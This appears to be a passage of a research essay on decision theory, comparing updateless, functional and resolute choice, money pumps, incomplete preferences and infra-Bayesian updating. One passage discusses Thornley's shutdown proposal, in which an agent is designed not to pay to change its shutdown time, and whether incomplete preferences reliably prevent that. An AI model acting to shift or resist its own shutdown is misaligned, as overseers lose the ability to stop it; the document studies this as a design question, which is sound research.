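An exploiter could still try to penalise an agent that chooses by policy. It could take $2 from anyone who refuses all three offers, but then A is no longer available for free, and an agent that pays $1 instead is making a sensible purchase. The exploiter could also take $2 from every agent that chooses by policy, whatever it chooses within the problem. In either case, the agent does not pay for something it could have kept. Working out a policy may use time and computing power, but backward induction does too.

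The fee does matter to an agent that isn't yet updateless. Suppose a sophisticated ticket holder could rewrite itself to keep the gamble, and the exploiter wants $1,000 to go away. Paying the exploiter leaves the agent with a score of 5.994. If rewriting itself costs $2,000, doing so leaves it with 5.988, so it pays the exploiter. Garrabrant's point that agents would choose to become updateless therefore depends on the change being cheap enough.

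People are usually in this position too, since they make resolutions at particular times, with some effort. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, treats FDT itself as a theory of commitment. If following FDT requires an act of commitment, someone could charge for that act, and Gustafsson's argument would apply again. The argument doesn't apply to Dai's program, which is built to return f*(X).

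### The same objection to functional decision theory

Critics of FDT have made an objection much like the objection to the Counter-Preferential Approach, though without mentioning money pumps or incoherent preferences. The best-known example is *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by the philosopher William MacAskill.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise kept it empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict its behaviour again.

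According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. Suppose avoiding the fire is worth V dollars to the agent. Being disposed to take Left costs it V/10²⁴ dollars on average, and being disposed to take Right costs $100 for certain. Judged in advance, Left is the better policy unless V is above 10²⁶ dollars, but the agent that acts on it can see the bomb.

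The wording leaves open whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that if the simulated agent sees an empty box, it will take Left for free, whatever the real agent would do on seeing a bomb. An agent that sees a bomb must then be in the rare case where the predictor erred, and a policy of taking Right there loses nothing. The July 2026 post removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered the situation in which the agent sees the bomb.

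MacAskill's underlying principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, is that an agent certain of its situation and of the results of its actions should choose the action with the highest utility. A version of this for preferences applies at the third offer of the upfront pump, where the agent knows that it can have A or C and prefers C, so it should take C. The principle doesn't decide the ticket holder's case, because the gamble could still go either way.

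The bomb is a harder case for policy choice than the money pump. An agent that refuses C in the pump still has A and hasn't paid for it, but an agent that takes Left in the bomb case dies because of a policy that would have saved it $100 if the predictor had been right. One can reject FDT's advice about the bomb and still think it reasonable to keep A.

Schwarz gives a less violent example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Somebody has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table".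 But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that agents following FDT get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. An agent following CDT does better once it is being blackmailed, but an agent following FDT is less likely to be blackmailed. Even an engineer who cared only about an agent's lifetime results would need to know its environment to choose between the theories, since somebody might punish agents for using FDT.

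In another of Schwarz's examples, a person is sure that having a child would make them miserable, but their father probably faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the person would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having the child. This example depends on treating two people's choices as outputs of one function, and nothing in a money pump with fixed offers corresponds to it.

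Schwarz's own suggestion, which is closer to Gustafsson's argument, is to change what an agent wants instead of giving it a new decision theory. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer than submit to blackmail, so it refuses even under CDT. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own cooperates with the twin. This uses the Revision Approach as a design method, since the agent's new preferences produce the behaviour that defenders of policy choice want.

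### Judging policies instead of acts

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of functional decision theory, replies to the bomb case by comparing the agent to a calculator adding 34 and 42, and the predictor to a person who predicts that it will answer 76. The calculator's answer and the person's prediction both depend on the addition function. If the agent's choice and the predictor's prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure in the same way, then supposing that the agent takes Left means supposing that the simulation probably took Left too. This reply has little bearing on the money pumps, because the exploiter makes the same offers whatever the agent is like.

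Abram Demski, who researches decision theories for AI, gives a reply that does carry over. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski says UDT "gets the highest expected value with respect to its own prior". Demski thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should also have in mind a definite process by which agents come to face it, and should judge the agents by how well they do across that whole process. In the bomb case, almost every agent disposed to take Left finds an empty box and saves $100.

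MacAskill had heard a version of this earlier and found it unattractive. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and finds that they prefer hummus. MacAskill says that they should still choose avocado, judged by their original beliefs. Demski answers that this confuses a policy with an act. The policy "eat whichever you turn out to like" is better by the original beliefs than "eat avocado whatever happens", so an updateless agent also chooses hummus. Demski's answer is correct and resolves the sandwich case, but it doesn't resolve the bomb case.

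MacAskill can also accept that taking Left is the better policy. He separates a standard for right acts from a procedure for making decisions, and suggests using CDT to evaluate both. On this view, being the kind of person who cooperates with a twin can be best even though cooperating is irrational. Similarly, in the upfront pump, a good designer might build an agent that refuses all three offers, even though refusing C is irrational for an agent that prefers it.

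Demski's reply explains why someone might want to build or become an agent that follows the best policy. For the ticket holder, it also helps to answer Gustafsson, because the policy is best by the agent's own ranking, which the agent still accepts when the million is available. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such ranking, so although its designer may be pleased that it kept A, the agent would have preferred C.

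### Which standard the agent has to meet

Gustafsson judges an agent by its preferences in every objection. Thoma examines that standard in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). In Thoma's example, someone on a coffee break plans to watch one episode of a television show and then get back to work. After one episode they want another, though later they will wish they had stopped at one.

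| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After one episode | Two | One episode | None |
| Later | One episode | None | Two |

A sophisticated chooser foresees the second episode and watches nothing, even though at every moment they prefer one episode to none.

To defend resoluteness, Gauthier first assesses ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's preferences, then counts an act as rational if the best way of deliberating supports it. Thoma objects that the viewer's preferences change during the break. After one episode, the viewer prefers a way of deliberating that allows a second, so there is no constant standard by which stopping is best.

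McClennen appeals instead to cooperation between the agent's earlier and later selves, because a resolution can leave both better off than sophisticated choice would. Thoma doubts the comparison with cooperation. If the later self is a separate person, it never agreed to the resolution. If it is the same person, it has changed its mind, and its new preferences replace the old ones.

Neither of these objections applies directly to a money pump, because the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Gauthier's argument is therefore more likely to work for the ticket holder, whose fixed ranking of prospects picks out one best policy, but less likely to work for an agent with cyclic preferences, which are also fixed but don't make any policy best. McClennen's test has the same problem. Every self in the upfront pump prefers A to A⁻, which is a reason to be resolute. But every self also prefers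 C to A, B to C, and A⁻ to B, so the selves would abandon each agreement for another that they all preferred.

Thoma concludes that preferences may be the wrong standard. They might express a person's deeper desires badly, as when the viewer forgets for ten minutes how much the work matters. If those desires consistently favour watching only one episode, stopping after it is rational for that reason, and no theory of resoluteness is needed. Such a theory could still help in one special case Thoma mentions, where a person's desires fit several rankings equally well. Sticking to one ranking then prevents a result that is worse on all of them.

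The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou goes further and defends cyclic preferences themselves. Thoma discusses Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023) in *Preferences* (2024). According to Thoma, Andreou and people who argue from money pumps both think that rational agents don't knowingly end up with something clearly bad by their own standards. But Andreou denies that this makes disorderly preferences irrational.

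*Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, a chapter by Andreou, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. People compare options with one another, and they also place them in categories, such as good or terrible. Rational choice has to take both into account. Someone crossing a lawn may prefer each extra crossing to stopping, but also regard a ruined lawn as a terrible result. That gives them a reason to stop at some point, even though they would prefer to cross once more. On this view, instrumental rationality sometimes requires restraint from an agent whose cyclic preferences are themselves rational.

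This directly challenges the objection against the Counter-Preferential Approach. Gustafsson assumes that an agent's preferences between outcomes capture everything it cares about, so nothing else could justify turning down C. If Andreou is right, an outcome's category can justify it. Categories help most when the loss is large, as in the version of the upfront pump that costs over $1,000,000. They help less when the loss is a single dollar, because A and A⁻ will usually fall into the same category. Andreou treats the money pump as a related puzzle that needs its own solution.

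## The view that choosing a whole policy makes the agent coherent

The first three views disagree about whether an agent can defend incoherent preferences by choosing a whole policy. A fourth view is that an agent that chooses this way is already coherent in the sense that matters. On this view, coherence is required of whole policies rather than single steps, and an agent that meets this requirement maximises expected utility.

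Whether this is right depends on what "coherent" describes:

- It may describe behaviour in one decision tree. An agent is coherent in this sense if an expected utility maximiser could have made the same choices there.
- It may describe dispositions across many possible trees. This requires a single utility function that fits everything the agent would choose in all of them.
- It may describe the agent's underlying attitudes, which are coherent if its preferences satisfy the four axioms listed in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

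Money pump arguments often move from one sense of "coherent" to another. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz describes the usual argument as a step from attitudes that violate the axioms to a disposition to make choices that are certain to lose. Thornley argues in the post *There are no coherence theorems* that this step is not a theorem, because it needs substantive assumptions that may be false. The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved concerns only attitudes.

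### Fallenstein's choice among tables

Benja Fallenstein's 2012 argument for expected utility is about attitudes and doesn't rely on money pumps. Fallenstein grants that an agent might violate an axiom only where nobody could exploit it, but argues that such an agent would still lack a consistent direction in which to steer the future.

A perfect reasoner could work out in advance what to do in every conceivable situation and write the answers in a lookup table. Its only choice would then be which table to use. People can't do this, so Fallenstein imagines giving the job to an AI that can compare all the possible tables and pick the best with a formula that ranks them by their prospects.

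Fallenstein uses a bet to argue that this ranking must satisfy independence. Omega will toss a fair coin and asks the player to bet in advance. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3 percent chance that Omega will be called away, in which case the player gets a science fiction book instead. Someone who knew that Omega would be there would bet on heads. Someone who knew that Omega would be away wouldn't care which side to bet on, and the bet has no effect on whether Omega leaves. So the player should bet on heads, whatever the book is worth, as independence requires.

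Fallenstein thinks the attractiveness of an action should follow the same rule as the probability of a hypothesis. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it unchanged, a reasoner should already find the hypothesis more likely before seeing the result.

The bet makes the independence axiom look easier to accept than it is. Betting on heads gives the same chance of winning as betting on tails, with a bigger prize, so anyone who likes money will bet on heads whether or not they accept the axiom. Garrabrant's example of a couple, Alice and Bob, has the same structure but is a harder case. They would choose Boston if they knew the job offer wouldn't come, so by Fallenstein's reasoning Boston should be their fallback, but they choose Atlanta.

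Garrabrant would accept most of Fallenstein's premises. His geometric rule ranks every lottery, and the ranking depends only on the probabilities of each lottery's outcomes. But he would reject the premise that one may value an option by supposing that some event has happened and ignoring what would have happened otherwise, since those other possibilities still matter for Alice and Bob.

Fallenstein answers appeals to fairness with the case of a parent who, like Machina's mother with the treat, would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets an old car. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, if either answer was equally likely. If not, the parent cares about the procedure, and the procedure belongs in the description of the outcome. But a child's 50 percent chance of getting the car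 is not a feature of how the world turns out, so nobody can steer towards it. On this view, in the case of Alice and Bob, Bob either gets the offer or doesn't, and his earlier 80 percent chance is never something he has. Garrabrant has to hold that a fair spread of chances can be worth having even though no single outcome contains it.

This disagreement doesn't depend on whether the agent chooses between tables, though *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that it does. The post accepts Fallenstein's argument for a reasoner that surveys every possible history at once, but objects that real agents live in time. Yet a reasoner outside time could score each table by the six-world rule, which adds a bonus for being paid in every world, and pick the one with the highest score. It would violate independence without ever facing a second decision. Fallenstein's argument therefore gives agents a reason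 to have coherent attitudes, which applies equally whether they decide step by step or choose a policy, but it doesn't show that choosing a policy makes them coherent.

### One series of choices

A critic of Thornley came closer to showing this. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule settles on an acceptable policy and carries it out. According to the critic, anyone who watched one series of the agent's actions and knew its beliefs about the world could construct a utility function that would have produced those actions. The critic concluded that the agent's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent with complete preferences.

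The claim is correct for a single series of choices, and not only when preferences are incomplete. In a tree without chance events, one can assign a utility of 1 to the outcome the agent reached and 0 to every other. The cyclic agent that refuses all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump acts like someone who likes A best. The ticket holder's choices also fit a utility function, although the critic thought that preferences violating independence might be an exception. Someone who valued every dollar equally would refuse to pay the fee and would keep an even chance of $3 million instead of taking $1 million.

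Thornley replied that these agents choose differently when they face the same options outside a sequence of trades. In the standard money pump, a resolute agent with cyclic preferences may plan to stop at B, so it refuses A⁻ at the third offer. If it faces only a choice between B and A⁻, it takes A⁻. No utility function can rank each above the other.

The ticket holder fails the same test. Set the utility of receiving nothing at 0. Before the draw, keeping the gamble gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and swapping gives a two-in-three chance of $1 million. An expected utility maximiser plans to keep the gamble only if

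$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,u(\$3\text{m}) \geq \tfrac{2}{3}\,u(\$1\text{m}), \quad\text{so}\quad u(\$3\text{m}) \geq 2\,u(\$1\text{m}).$$

But when the ticket holder's only choice is between $1m for certain and the even gamble, it strictly prefers the $1m, which requires u($3m) to be less than 2u($1m).

Thornley describes an agent with incomplete preferences that trades A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to trade A for B⁺, a slightly improved B. The agent can do this because it has no preference between A and either version of B. A utility maximiser that willingly trades in both directions must value A and B equally, so it would value B⁺ more than A and accept the last offer.

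The critic answered that a utility maximiser who liked A best could make the same three choices. It could give up A knowing that it would soon get it back, since nothing requires it to reach A in the fewest trades. This is right if the agent foresees all three offers. Charging a small fee for each trade wouldn't expose the difference, because the Caprice Rule would then also forbid the round trip. Thornley's example works if each offer is the only one the agent faces. It shows that the agent's dispositions across trees are incoherent, but it doesn't refute the critic's claim about a single tree.

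Petersen, who proved the theorems about incomplete preferences, thinks the critic's claim is too easy to satisfy to be useful. One can always find a utility function that fits the choices an agent has already made, but predicting the next choice is harder. Suppose an agent prefers A⁺ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. An observer who treats this as indifference between A⁺ and B will correctly expect the agent not to choose A when all three are available. If the choice is then between A⁺, B and B⁺, the observer will predict B⁺ with certainty, but the agent may well take A⁺.

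Another response was that a designer might as well build an agent with complete preferences if such preferences could have produced the same behaviour. That would work if the designer knew exactly which decision tree the agent would face. Otherwise, the designer has to care about what the agent would do in other trees.

The critic's claim matters more if, as Nesov argued, an updateless agent only ever makes one decision. Its whole life is then a single decision tree, and some utility function fits everything it will ever do. But nobody can work out that function until they know which policy the agent chose, so the function can't explain the choice.

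### Paying to fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue for the stronger claim that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, which would make its attitudes themselves coherent.

Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Together they act like a single agent with incomplete preferences. David gives mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy the values 1, 2 and 3, and John gives them 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

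To see what they lose by this, suppose that half the time they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it only for anchovy, and the other half they hold anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni.

| Policy | What they end up with | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
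| Accept only anchovy | Always anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The vetoes produce the first row, but both friends would do better with the second, so they have a reason to sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. Once they sign, they act on a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a third party could charge for arranging such contracts.

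If one swap comes up more often than the other, the friends can randomise. Suppose they start with anchovy two-thirds of the time and mushroom one-third. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his half the time. They still get anchovy two-thirds of the time, but the remaining third is now pepperoni instead of mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Such an agent can choose probabilities for filling the gaps in its preferences so that the third option stays as likely as before, while some probability moves from the worse of the other two to the better. They also show that if an agent's preferences never have this pattern, a utility function can represent them. They conclude that only utility maximisers have no reason to change.

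They acknowledge several weaknesses. The friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the friends disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both would accept. And if the value of holding a pizza changes with time or news, the contract may have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that it covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, which he calls a "myopic veto rule". An agent following the Caprice Rule would compare all four policies in the table. It would exclude the first, because accepting both swaps is better on both utility functions, and could choose any of the others. No contract could then improve on its choice on both utility functions, so it would have no reason to pay for one.

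The critic who raised the point about single series tried to build a money pump from the same idea. In the improving pump, the agent can trade A for B and then B for A⁺. Before the pump starts, the exploiter offers to fill the gap in the agent's preferences for a fee. If the agent would decide each trade by tossing a fair coin, it expects to end up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A⁺ a quarter of the time. It could instead become an agent that always makes the first trade and then makes the second three times out of four. It would get B as often as before, and A⁺ whenever it would have kept A. If A⁺ is A plus a dollar, the change is worth up to 50 cents.

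This works against an agent that tosses coins, but the Caprice Rule never leaves an agent with A, so there is nothing to sell to it. The critic later accepted this and concluded that the rule makes any such self-modification pointless. Petersen draws the same conclusion about his own rule from his theorems.

The replies show that an agent doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences, but they don't give it a reason to keep them. If someone offered to turn its chosen policy into a strict preference for free, it would lose nothing in the decision tree it expected to face. So a designer who wants the gaps to last can't rely on the agent to protect them.

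### Whether following a plan fills the gaps

An agent might also come to act as if its preferences were complete without changing them. Petersen calls this "trammelling". It happens when an agent's earlier choices limit what it may choose later, until it always picks the same one of two options it has no preference between.

Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule with hay and water each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water, since it could just as well have set off towards the water.

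Surprises can cause some trammelling. An agent that has traded its egg for the album will refuse a surprise offer of the egg with a dollar less, although it would have no preference between that offer and the album if it considered only those two. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for trees without chance events. If no new outcomes appear, the agent's choices stay as open as they were. If new outcomes appear, we can sort outcomes into classes whose members the agent can all compare with each other, with eggs plus various sums of money in one class and albums plus various sums in another. The choice between the best egg and the best album always stays open if both are available. But the guarantee doesn't cover lesser options, and an agent may rarely see the best of each class again.

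Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule makes all the trammelling happen at the first step. As Wentworth understood it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Knowing that an AI system could have picked another plan does little to help predict what it will do.

Petersen answered that an agent that chose B from A, A⁺ and B might choose A⁺ if it faced the same choice again. A strict preference for B would rule that out. Wentworth's description also fits a fully resolute agent better than an agent that follows Petersen's rule, because the latter can still switch between acceptable plans.

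Even in one tree, an agent with incomplete preferences can make choices that no completion of those preferences would allow. Suppose an agent's two utility functions give one option 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. The Caprice Rule permits the third, because neither of the others is at least as good on both functions. But the agent prefers an even chance of the first two, worth 5 on each function, to the third. An expected utility maximiser with that preference must prefer at least one of the first two to the third. So if the agent can't randomise and takes the third, its choice fits some utility function, but none that agrees with its existing preferences.

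Wentworth then suggested that a better test is what the agent would pay for. Thornley's shutdown proposal requires a system that won't pay to change its shutdown time but will pay for better results for a given shutdown time. Suppose an agent refuses to pay ten cents to swap the egg for the album, or to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. A utility maximiser that refused both offers would have to value the extra dollar at no more than twenty cents. An agent with a gap can refuse both and still value the dollar at its full worth. So if each offer comes alone, no utility maximiser has the same dispositions as this agent.

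The result changes if the agent foresees both offers. Refusing both leaves it with the egg, while accepting both gives it the egg and eighty cents. The Caprice Rule then requires it to pay for the album, which it would not have done if that had been the only offer. Another of Petersen's critics raised this problem using the improving pump, where the agent must give up A for B because B can lead to A⁺. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either B or A⁺, so the gap between those two remains. The critic answered that the first trade is still compulsory. Both are right, but the critic's point is more worrying for the shutdown proposal. The gap remains in the agent's preferences and in the results it may aim for, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying to trade one option for the other when that trade can lead to something better.

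## Whether updateless choice and resolute choice are the same

In the money pumps, agents that followed UDT and resolute agents refused the same trades. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, describes a resolute agent as one that picks the strategy with the best probability distribution over outcomes and then follows it. UDT works the same way once another rule for ranking prospects replaces expected utility.

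McClennen's account and UDT both contain more than this, and they differ in what they add.

| | McClennen's resolute choice | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent adopt a plan at some time? | Yes, at the start of the decision tree | It need not, because it can work out the best policy when it acts |
| From where does it judge the plan? | From what it knows at the start of the tree | From its beliefs before any observation |
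| Does it update its beliefs? | It may, while keeping to the plan | Not when it compares policies |
| Do predictors and copies matter? | The theory does not cover them | Yes, as part of what a policy leads to |
| Why follow the plan? | Earlier and later selves both gain | An agent able to rewrite itself would choose to work this way |

### An agent that never made a plan

Updateless choice and resolute choice differ in counterfactual mugging. Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for $100. Under UDT, the agent pays because paying was the better policy before the toss.

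It is less clear what McClennen's agent should do. Lotito writes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that a resolute agent lets its judgement at the first decision point settle what it does at later ones. For Nesov's agent, the first decision point is Omega's request, and the best plan from there is to refuse.

A footnote in McClennen's book, which the philosopher Adrian Piper quotes in the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, suggests a different answer. McClennen allows that an agent that never resolved anything may still treat as relevant what it "would have resolved to do" if it had considered the matter. An agent that acted on that hypothetical resolution would pay Omega. But Piper also reports that McClennen resisted separating resolute choice from its practical benefits, so it matters whether Nesov's agent gets any of those benefits.

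McClennen wanted a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out. Piper illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. If she can't trust herself, she will have a dentist wire her jaw shut. When temptation comes, she would most like to abandon the diet, but she would still rather keep to it than have her jaw wired. Her earlier self also prefers dieting without the wire, so both selves are better off if she is resolute.

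The same test gives different results for the ticket holder and for Nesov's agent.

| Later self | What it would most like | What it gets if resolute | What it would have had otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene, when tempted | To abandon the diet | The diet | A wired jaw |
| Ticket holder, after winning | A certain $1 million | The gamble | The gamble, minus the $1,000 fee |
| Nesov's agent, after tails | To keep its $100 | A loss of $100 | No loss |

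The ticket holder gains from being resolute because the alternative was to pay the exploiter. Nesov's agent gains nothing from it after tails. It would gain if it had known about the game in advance and could have paid $5 to bind itself to handing over the $100. An agent that expected to refuse otherwise would have bought the binding and been $105 poorer after tails, while a resolute agent would have been only $100 poorer. But Nesov's agent had no such chance, so by McClennen's standard of cooperation between selves, it should refuse. The footnote allows the agent to consider a hypothetical resolution, but doesn't give it a reason to act on one.

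Piper would drop the requirement that both selves benefit and base resolute choice on the coherence of the self. On this reading, someone may have to act as though carrying out a commitment they never made. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, which contains Piper's chapter, gives the example of Phoebe, who must drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital even if she never promised to, because she had committed herself to being his friend. This reading covers more than explicit plans, but it still requires an actual commitment, and Nesov's agent has made none that bears on Omega.

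McClennen's text therefore supports more than one reading. In some passages that Piper quotes, a resolute agent is committed to the plan it settled on and sees each later choice as a point at which to continue it. Elsewhere, resoluteness seems to mean being sensitive to the whole tree, including branches that are now closed. An agent following UDT has that sensitivity without needing the commitment. On one of the accounts that Gustafsson found in McClennen, the agent prefers outcomes in which it has kept its plan. Piper's report that McClennen dismissed the idea of basing resoluteness on a mere taste for consistency is some evidence against that account.

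### Where the agent stands when it judges a plan

Thornley prefers to call what protects an agent from money pumps "resolute choice" rather than "updatelessness". He finds "updatelessness" misleading because an agent can stick to a plan while updating its beliefs. He also thinks that posts on UDT use the word to mean something importantly different from making a plan and keeping to it.

The first point is correct. The ticket holder can be certain that its ticket has won and still keep the gamble because it planned to. An agent following UDT also knows what it has observed, but doesn't use those observations to score its policies.

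The two agents can act differently because they evaluate plans from different starting points. Suppose an agent originally thought it was equally likely to meet Omega or No-mega. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. The agent meets Omega, who explains the game and then tosses the coin. A resolute agent whose tree begins at this meeting plans to pay, because that is the better plan before the toss, and it pays after tails. An updateless agent still gives even odds to meeting No-mega, which makes refusing the better policy, so it refuses. This reverses Nesov's original case, where the updateless agent pays and the resolute one apparently doesn't.

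Resolute choice also gives less guidance when someone can predict the agent. In an ordinary decision tree, what the agent receives after heads doesn't depend on what it would have done after tails. A resolute agent can choose among plans whose prospects include that dependence, but someone first has to work out which outcomes depend on the plan. FDT tries to do this for predictions and copies, while McClennen's theory has no comparable method.

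The usual defence of updateless choice is that an updating agent would gain by rewriting itself before the toss. This doesn't give Nesov's agent a reason to pay either, unless it was already updateless, because rewriting itself to pay after the coin lands tails would cost it $100 and bring it nothing.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines two other ways to defend resoluteness. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision, but this doesn't help an agent that never made one. The other is that if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational to act in accordance with it. This could support paying Omega, but only if the agent judges the benefit using the beliefs it had before the toss. If it used its beliefs after learning that the coin landed tails, it would see no benefit in deliberating in a way that leads to paying.

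### Later selves that can refuse

The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray made resolute choice exact in a different way from UDT, by turning McClennen's idea of cooperation between selves into a procedure. His paper *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) starts from a case where sophisticated choice is certain to lose money. The case goes as follows, with the small bonuses set at $1 and $2.

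An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will toss a coin and draw one ball. The agent can wait to see how the coin lands, or before the toss it can take a combined bet that pays $1 for certain and another $100 if the results are heads and black, or tails and yellow. If it waits and the coin lands heads, it can choose a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red, or one that pays $2 for certain and another $100 if the ball is black. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

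Suppose the agent dislikes unknown odds and values each bet by the lowest average payoff the urn might give. Such preferences violate the sure-thing principle. After heads, red is worth $33.33, but black is worth only $2 because there may be no black balls. After tails, yellow is worth only $2 because there may be no yellow balls. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would choose red after either result, so it values waiting at $33.33. It values the combined bet at $34.33, because the coin makes the chance of winning exactly one in three whatever the urn contains, so it takes the combined bet. But if it had waited and chosen black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have won in the same cases and received $1 more.

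A plan is dominated if another available plan never pays less and sometimes pays more. Jaffray's method avoids dominated plans in three steps:

1. Assign arbitrary positive probabilities to the possible events, and use ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest average payoff. Repeat this with several other sets of probabilities. None of the resulting plans is dominated, because a plan that dominated it would have had a higher average.
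2. Remove every step from the tree that belongs to none of these plans.
3. Work backwards through what is left, letting the agent's real preferences at each point guide the choice among the remaining plans.

In the limited version, each later self accepts a plan only if its loss compared with its best option is within a fixed limit. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, simplifies this to a series of vetoes. In the urn example, the combined bet is ruled out immediately because it is dominated. The self that has seen heads values black $31.33 lower than red, and vetoes any plan that includes black unless it will tolerate a loss that large. The self that has seen tails does the same with yellow. If both are tolerant enough, the agent adopts the black-and-yellow plan, which was worth $35.33 at the start. Otherwise, it bets on red both times, which is worse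 than its favourite plan but not a certain loss. In other trees, the selves may veto every plan, and then cooperation fails.

Jaffray notes that if the later selves are completely flexible, the procedure selects the plan judged best at the start. UDT would select that plan too if it ranked prospects by the same rule. UDT is therefore like the case where later selves are completely flexible, while Jaffray's procedure adds a measure of how much a later self will give up. Jaffray's procedure is also more practical, because the agent compares a limited number of plans instead of all of them.

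Jaffray also considers a weaker agreement, in which each self promises only that its step will belong to some undominated plan. This is enough to stop money pumps. But the agent can still take its first step from one undominated plan and its second from another, and the combination can be dominated. Dai's first version of UDT failed for a similar reason when two copies of an agent had to coordinate.

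### Update rules that depend on the plan

Jaffray's later selves carry out a plan they would not have chosen themselves. Some economists have instead looked for update rules that make the later self want to carry out the earlier plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed such rules in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), for agents that consider a set of probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. After an event, such an agent keeps only some of the distributions and updates them by Bayes' rule. Its selection depends on the event, the available options and the plan it chose earlier.

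In the urn example, the agent that planned to bet on black after heads could keep only the distributions with at least 30 black balls. A bet on black is then worth at least $35.33 and a bet on red $33.33, so the agent prefers black. After tails, it would keep only the distributions with at least 30 yellow balls. The coin gives no information about the urn, so this difference comes from the plan, not from evidence. The updated distributions are therefore hard to interpret as beliefs about the urn, and are better understood as a way of making the agent follow its plan.

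The infra-Bayesian update, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, doesn't discard any distributions. The agent keeps a record, for each one, of the payoffs it would have expected in the branches that did not occur. Suppose it observes event E, and g(ω) is what its plan would have paid in each excluded case ω. It then values a way of continuing that pays f(ω) by

$$\min_m \Big[\sum_{\omega\in E} m(\omega)f(\omega) + \sum_{\omega\notin E} m(\omega)g(\omega)\Big],$$

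where m ranges over the distributions the agent started with. The full rule also rescales these values, which doesn't change their order.

Let x be the unknown share of black balls, which lies between 0 and 2/3. After heads, an agent that would have bet on yellow after tails makes these calculations:

$$\text{black: } \tfrac12(2+100x)+\tfrac12\big(2+100(\tfrac23-x)\big)\approx 35.33$$

$$\text{red: } \min_x\Big[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{100}{3}+\tfrac12\big(2+100(\tfrac23-x)\big)\Big]\approx 17.67$$

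The unknown share cancels out in the first line because fewer black balls would have meant more yellow ones. The agent therefore bets on black, as planned. UDT defines the best policy but doesn't specify how an agent could carry it out step by step without going back to its original beliefs each time. The infra-Bayesian update lets agents that choose by the worst case do this.

The formula alone doesn't cover Omega, because it treats the payoffs in the excluded branches as fixed. Kosoy and Appel handle predictors by including every possible prediction among the agent's hypotheses and assigning the highest possible reward wherever the agent's behaviour contradicts the prediction. An agent that plans for the worst case then ignores the false predictions.

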